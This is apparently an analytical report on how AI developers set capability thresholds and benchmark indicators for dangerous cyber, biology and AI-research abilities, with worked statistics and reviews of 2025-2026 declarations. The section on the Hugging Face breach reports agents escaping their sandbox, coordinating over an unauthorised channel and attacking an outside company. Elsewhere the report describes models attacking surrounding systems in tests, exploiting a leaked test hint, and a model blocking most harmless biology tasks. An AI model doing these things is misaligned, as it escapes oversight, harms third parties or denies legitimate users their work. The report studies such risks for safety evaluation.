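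Suppose a developer's tests understate models' ability by 10 points on average. Dangerous models would then average 60 on these tests instead of 70, so the early warning threshold should fall from 53.6 to 43.6. If the size of the error also varies between models, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of dangerous models' measured scores rises from 10 to √(10² + 5²), or 11.2, and the threshold falls to 41.6. The total safety margin is then 12 points, and the model that scored 50 now sets off the warning.

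The table shows how this margin depends on the elicitation gap, the amount of ability that the tests fail to reveal. It assumes the gap is the same for harmless and dangerous models, and each threshold misses 5% of dangerous models.

| Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Early warning threshold | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 53.6 | 20% |
| 10 points | 0 points | 43.6 | 20% |
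| 10 points | 5 points | 41.6 | 28% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 36.7 | 45% |

A gap of known size causes no extra false alarms, because the developer can correct for it exactly. If the size is uncertain, the developer needs a margin, which does cause extra false alarms. A developer that assumed a gap and lowered its threshold to 43.6 when its elicitation was already perfect would flag 56% of harmless models.

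It is therefore worth measuring the gap before choosing a margin. METR asks developers to study how scores change with elicitation effort. If the score is still rising at the greatest effort the testers tried, they have probably underestimated the model. Developers could also retest old models with new tools to see how much higher they score.

A developer shouldn't count the same error twice when setting the margin. In the invented example, the original standard deviation of 10 already includes 6 points of measurement noise, so the developer shouldn't add sampling error again. The developer also shouldn't raise the threshold to allow for cheating, because the effect of cheating on scores varies so much between models. It is safer to block the cheating and repeat the test.

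The indicator needs no margin for uncertainty, but it has to reflect the average gap. If the developer's tests understate scores by ten points on average, the developer can either publish an indicator of 60 for scores from those tests or keep the indicator at 70 and add ten points to the model's score. Doing both would count the gap twice.

### Matching the test conditions

A developer can compare a score with an indicator only if both are based on the same tools, number of attempts and budget. Suppose the indicator of 70 is based on four attempts per question, with credit if any is right. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right on each attempt would score 50 with one attempt and 94 with four. With one attempt, the model seems to be 20 points below the indicator, but with four it would be 24 points above. Extra attempts usually raise scores less on real tests, because models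 get some questions right every time and others never.

The reasoning budget matters in the same way. When Jain tested Claude Opus 4.8 without access to leaked solutions, it scored 74.4% on another coding benchmark at its lowest effort setting and 82.0% at its highest. OpenAI now publishes scores at several effort levels instead of a single number. Anyone setting an indicator for such a test has to specify the assumed effort level.

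The right test conditions depend on the attacker. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI averages the results of three single-attempt runs, partly because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, a model gets credit for anything it achieves in any of five runs. Both rules are reasonable, but an indicator based on one would be meaningless for scores calculated under the other.

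A usable indicator might therefore be "70% on version 2.1, with web search, one attempt and two hours per task, using a model that doesn't refuse" (again an invented example). If a better harness appears, the developer should retest the model and re-estimate the indicator with it. Updating only the model's score would make the model seem closer to the danger threshold than it is, and updating only the indicator would make it seem further away.

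## What models declared past a threshold had scored

Since May 2025, developers have declared that several of their models are, or may be, past a capability threshold. An indicator is a forecast of what a model past the threshold would score, so these models' results are the first real check on indicators. The check works only if the model is past the threshold, and most of the declarations don't establish that.

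### Precautionary and positive declarations

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Three other companies soon joined Anthropic in saying that their models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in July 2025, then Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 in August. OpenAI took the same precaution for hacking in February 2026 by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

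A positive finding means the developer has evidence of the ability itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's work on real software as "important evidence" of High capability in cybersecurity.

| Declaration | Threshold | Result | Score fixed beforehand | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, biology | Uplift of 2.5 in attack planning | Uplift of 5 | Anthropic could not rule the danger out |
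| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | Around or above human level on biology tests | Indicative thresholds | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Low success on the harder challenges OpenAI chose later | Indicative thresholds on hacking tests | Precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High, cybersecurity | 96.7% on hacking challenges | An indicative threshold, which Sol exceeded | Tests, including long attempts on real software |
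| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | 100% on ExploitBench | None for ExploitBench | All the evidence together, including working attacks on hardened software |
| Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Doubled pace of progress | 1.88 times the earlier pace | 2 times | Progress expected from future models |

Models declared past a threshold as a precaution are poor examples of dangerous models because many of them may be harmless. In the earlier worked example, dangerous models averaged 70, harmless ones averaged 45, and models were flagged if they exceeded the early warning threshold of 53.6. If the prior chance that a model has crossed the danger threshold is 20%, only 55% of the flagged models are dangerous, and the flagged models average about 66 instead of 70. If the prior is 5%, only a fifth are dangerous and the average falls to about 62.

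By July 2026, newer models had saturated most of OpenAI's original hacking challenges, so OpenAI chose 63 replacements that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it would presumably score below the High threshold on the new set. That low score would result from how OpenAI picked the challenges, so it would be weak evidence of what a High model should be expected to score.

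### Biology scores that could support either conclusion

OpenAI's biology ratings are still precautionary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High in biology but adds that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI ran four tests, each with an indicative threshold based on experts' scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
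|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

Astra exceeds three of the thresholds if refusals count as correct, and OpenAI may retire two of those three tests because models seem to have saturated them. Astra scored below the ProtocolQA threshold, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If both models can help a novice make a known biological weapon, ProtocolQA's 54% threshold is too high to give early warning, because two dangerous models in a row have scored below it. If neither can, ProtocolQA may be the only one of the four tests that classified them correctly. OpenAI doesn't know which is true, so its declaration doesn't show whether the threshold is too high.

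For the Critical level in biology, which no model is known to have reached, OpenAI has published something close to METR's indicators. It set a score for each of four design tests, basing three of the scores partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says setting those three was "difficult" and expects to revise its methods.

Astra is below all four thresholds. One test measures how well a model predicts whether altered versions of a gene-therapy virus will assemble. The threshold is a correlation of 0.600 with the laboratory results. A simple baseline gets 0.288, and Astra got 0.528, 77% of the way from the baseline to the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.529, so a model that was much better at hacking made no progress here.

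OpenAI is also retiring two older Critical tests, whose thresholds drew on a survey of 20 experts. On the first, the threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0%. Some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable name in the test environment that each problem had one right answer. On the second, the threshold was a 90% win rate against a freely available design program, and Astra won 11% of the time. The answers on that test came from another predictive model, so a high score might have meant only that a model had learned to copy the predictive model's mistakes. No model came near either threshold before the tests became obsolete, so nobody will find out whether the experts chose well.

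### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept testing, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met it.

OpenAI first reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must build an attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running its own code.

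OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated this result, since the flaws were public. On one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With only 20 flaws in the set, the 95% confidence interval for a model that succeeds on half of them extends about 22 percentage points on either side.

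Probably the most important evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. The experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to that release in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

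GPT-5.6 Sol had failed a similar test two months earlier. In OpenAI's VulnLMP evaluation, it had several days and a lot of computing power to attack hardened software. Sol found promising flaws and turned some of them into parts of an attack, but it never produced a complete one. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, and treated the lack of a complete attack as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical.

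### Whether a score fixed in advance would have worked

Suppose OpenAI had announced in July that a model would be Critical if it built a complete working attack on hardened software without human help. This rule would have classified Astra, but not Sol, as Critical, which matches OpenAI's verdicts. But it would have required observing the dangerous ability directly, like OpenAI's threshold for faster AI research, rather than inferring it from a benchmark score. OpenAI also retired VulnLMP before it assessed Astra, so the two models did not take the same test.

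Several benchmarks could have separated the two models as well. Irregular, a security company, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

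A cut-off of 30% on FrontierCyber would have put each model in the category OpenAI chose. But nobody had published such a cut-off in July, and it is easy to pick one after seeing both scores. OpenAI could hardly have set thresholds on Sandbox Bench and SRE-Bench, which were not yet among its tests. FrontierCyber was available but changed between the two assessments. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in the results OpenAI published in July and 34 of 226 (15%) in those it published in September, so it would have crossed a 12% cut-off only in the second assessment.

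If OpenAI's verdicts are right, and if models become dangerous at about the same score, the crossing point on FrontierCyber is between 15% and 38%. No developer had this information before September. The range is wide, though, and a third model could easily contradict it by being dangerous at 12% or harmless at 45%.

Irregular's results also don't obviously support the Critical verdict. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts had given Astra web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies of itself as helpers, whereas Irregular tested without access to the public internet. If OpenAI had seen only Irregular's results, it might reasonably have kept Astra at High.

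The perfect score on ExploitBench is even less informative about where an indicator should be. It implies only that the indicator is at or below 100%, which is true by definition. Astra might have become dangerous when an earlier version scored 60%, or only after it had reached the maximum. ExploitBench can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a model stops gaining points once it has solved everything. OpenAI had listed the test as "informational" for Sol and set no threshold on it.

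Public hacking tests had begun to lose their value well before this. Slater, whose company uses AI to attack its clients' systems and find weaknesses, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the company had concluded by late 2025 that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated".

### Declarations since October 2026

Among newer models, the same ExploitBench score can accompany opposite verdicts. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, almost saturates the test. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached its upper cyber threshold, which requires a model to run whole operations alone, using new attack methods and adapting. An ExploitBench indicator of 95% would have matched OpenAI's verdict on Astra and contradicted Anthropic's on Mythos 5.2. Both companies could be right, because their thresholds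 differ. Thezvi points out that Anthropic doesn't explain what result would have changed its mind.

OpenAI has declared a second model Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, a cheap model for high-volume office work, solves 50.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI rated High, solved 21.5%. The new score is useful because it is far from the maximum. But Terminal-Bench covers ordinary programming, so a model could make the same gain by getting better at fixing web pages.

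Google's declarations are still precautionary. In its October safety assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google could not rule out that the model had crossed several thresholds, as thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has tried to derive a warning level from the log-perplexity of past models, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models scored below 0.8, and it expects more between 0.68 and 0.70.

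This resembles an indicator because it links a measurement to abilities that models at that level turned out to have. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that Pachocki doesn't know what the next abilities will be, so the range from 0.68 to 0.70 isn't an estimate for any particular danger threshold.

In cybersecurity, the targets also change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) argues that clear thresholds are inherently hard to set because people keep finding new flaws and fixing old ones. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. OpenAI also reported the flaws Astra found to the software's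 maintainers. If they fix enough of them, a model as capable as Astra could fail the same test next year. A developer would then have to decide whether the danger had fallen or the test had become harder.

### The Hugging Face breach

A developer could also make the opposite error and rate a model below a threshold it had crossed. The best place to look for such an error is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack.

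OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the breach, but its August and September posts about Astra don't name the models that were, so outsiders can't match the breach with a set of scores or a rating. On 7 August, after the breach, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's response as better containment, wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements. OpenAI doesn't seem to have reconsidered any model's capability rating.

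The breach could be consistent with a High rating. A High model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and breaking into one company may be an example of that. A Critical model must be able to carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. These agents apparently chose the target themselves, which makes the breach look closer to Critical. Which rating fits depends on how novel the attack was and how well Hugging Face had protected itself, and neither can be determined from a benchmark score.

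The number of agents also matters. OpenAI allowed Astra up to 64 helpers in its hardest test, while about ten times as many agents took part in the breach. If a group that large can do things a smaller one can't, the test score understates the danger.

The breach also depended on what the agents were inclined to do, which capability tests don't measure. OpenAI later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable hacker, so a capability score would have ranked them in the wrong order for this risk. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, which suggests that the main failure was containment. That seems plausible, but it would be much easier to check if OpenAI named the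 models.

### A threshold with a number

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the second depends on what Anthropic expects from future models. The policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" the faster progress.

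According to the card, progress had become an estimated 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic recalculated the estimate 100 times to test its stability, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Whether the threshold had been met therefore depends on whether one treats 2 as an indicator or as an early warning threshold. A company that acts on its best estimate would not declare a crossing, because 1.88 is below 2, but a company that wants to be 95% sure it hasn't crossed would have to declare one, because 2 is well within the interval. thezvi takes the cautious view and argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as past the threshold.

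METR reached a similar estimate after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before (roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably caused most of the change. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team disagreed about some of this, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole at Google.

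Anthropic's threshold, like OpenAI's for AI research, measures the outcome directly and has the same drawback. Anthropic warned investors that it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The later Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 have not reached CB-2 either. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to CB-2, so an indicator estimated for the older wording might no longer apply.

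The evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes partly from an exercise in which specialists used the model on difficult research problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in time without the model.

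These effects are large and nearly doubled from one model to the next. Anthropic bases its case against a crossing on the quality of the reports. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The blogger thezvi agrees with the verdict but doubts that this method will detect when a model does cross. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a feasibility score of 5, or 30 days of saved work, would have counted as a crossing.

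Anthropic anticipated such cases when it explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a company may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". In the worked example, this zone would run from the early warning threshold of 53.6 to the rule-in score of 61.4. A developer whose models gained two points a month would cross it in about four months. If the developer were also uncertain by ten points about the average score of dangerous models, the early warning threshold would fall to 46.7 and its models would take about seven months to cross the zone.

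### Intermediate warning levels

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. At present, a company needs evidence that a model can help with almost the whole process of developing a novel weapon to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but only one missing step to conclude that it hasn't. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, some step will nearly always be in doubt, and companies will tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed CB-2, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

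A warning level would instead depend on something a company can measure, such as how much time specialists save or how often they have to correct the model. Each level would concern one obstacle to making a weapon, and a model that reached the level would trigger a safeguard the company had chosen in advance. For example, if the level had been ten working days saved (an invented figure), Opus 5.5 would have been below it and Mythos 5.2 above. Anthropic would then have had to add the safeguard or explain publicly why it wasn't needed.

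Companies already add safeguards when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so for Opus 4, and it also added them to Mythos 5 despite finding that the model was below CB-2. This somewhat weakens the case for new levels, but these safeguards are discretionary, so a company can remove them.

A stronger objection is that a missing step can make a model safe, as bottleneck assessments assume, so a warning about each ability would exaggerate the danger. False alarms also do harm. Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, which hinders many harmless scientists.

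Warning levels can also stop being informative once every new model exceeds them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached it too. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro has greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but is still between the alert threshold and the critical level. The alert threshold can't show how much closer the latest model is to the critical level. To show that, Google would need a series of levels, and would have to keep adding more as models improved.

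Intermediate levels are probably still worth having for biology, because a company can set them without knowing how a dangerous model would perform. It only has to decide how much help it will let a model give before adding a safeguard. For the same reason, they can't replace an indicator. Outsiders could learn from a level of ten saved days when Anthropic would add a safeguard, but not whether a model that could help create a novel weapon would save specialists 20 days or 200.
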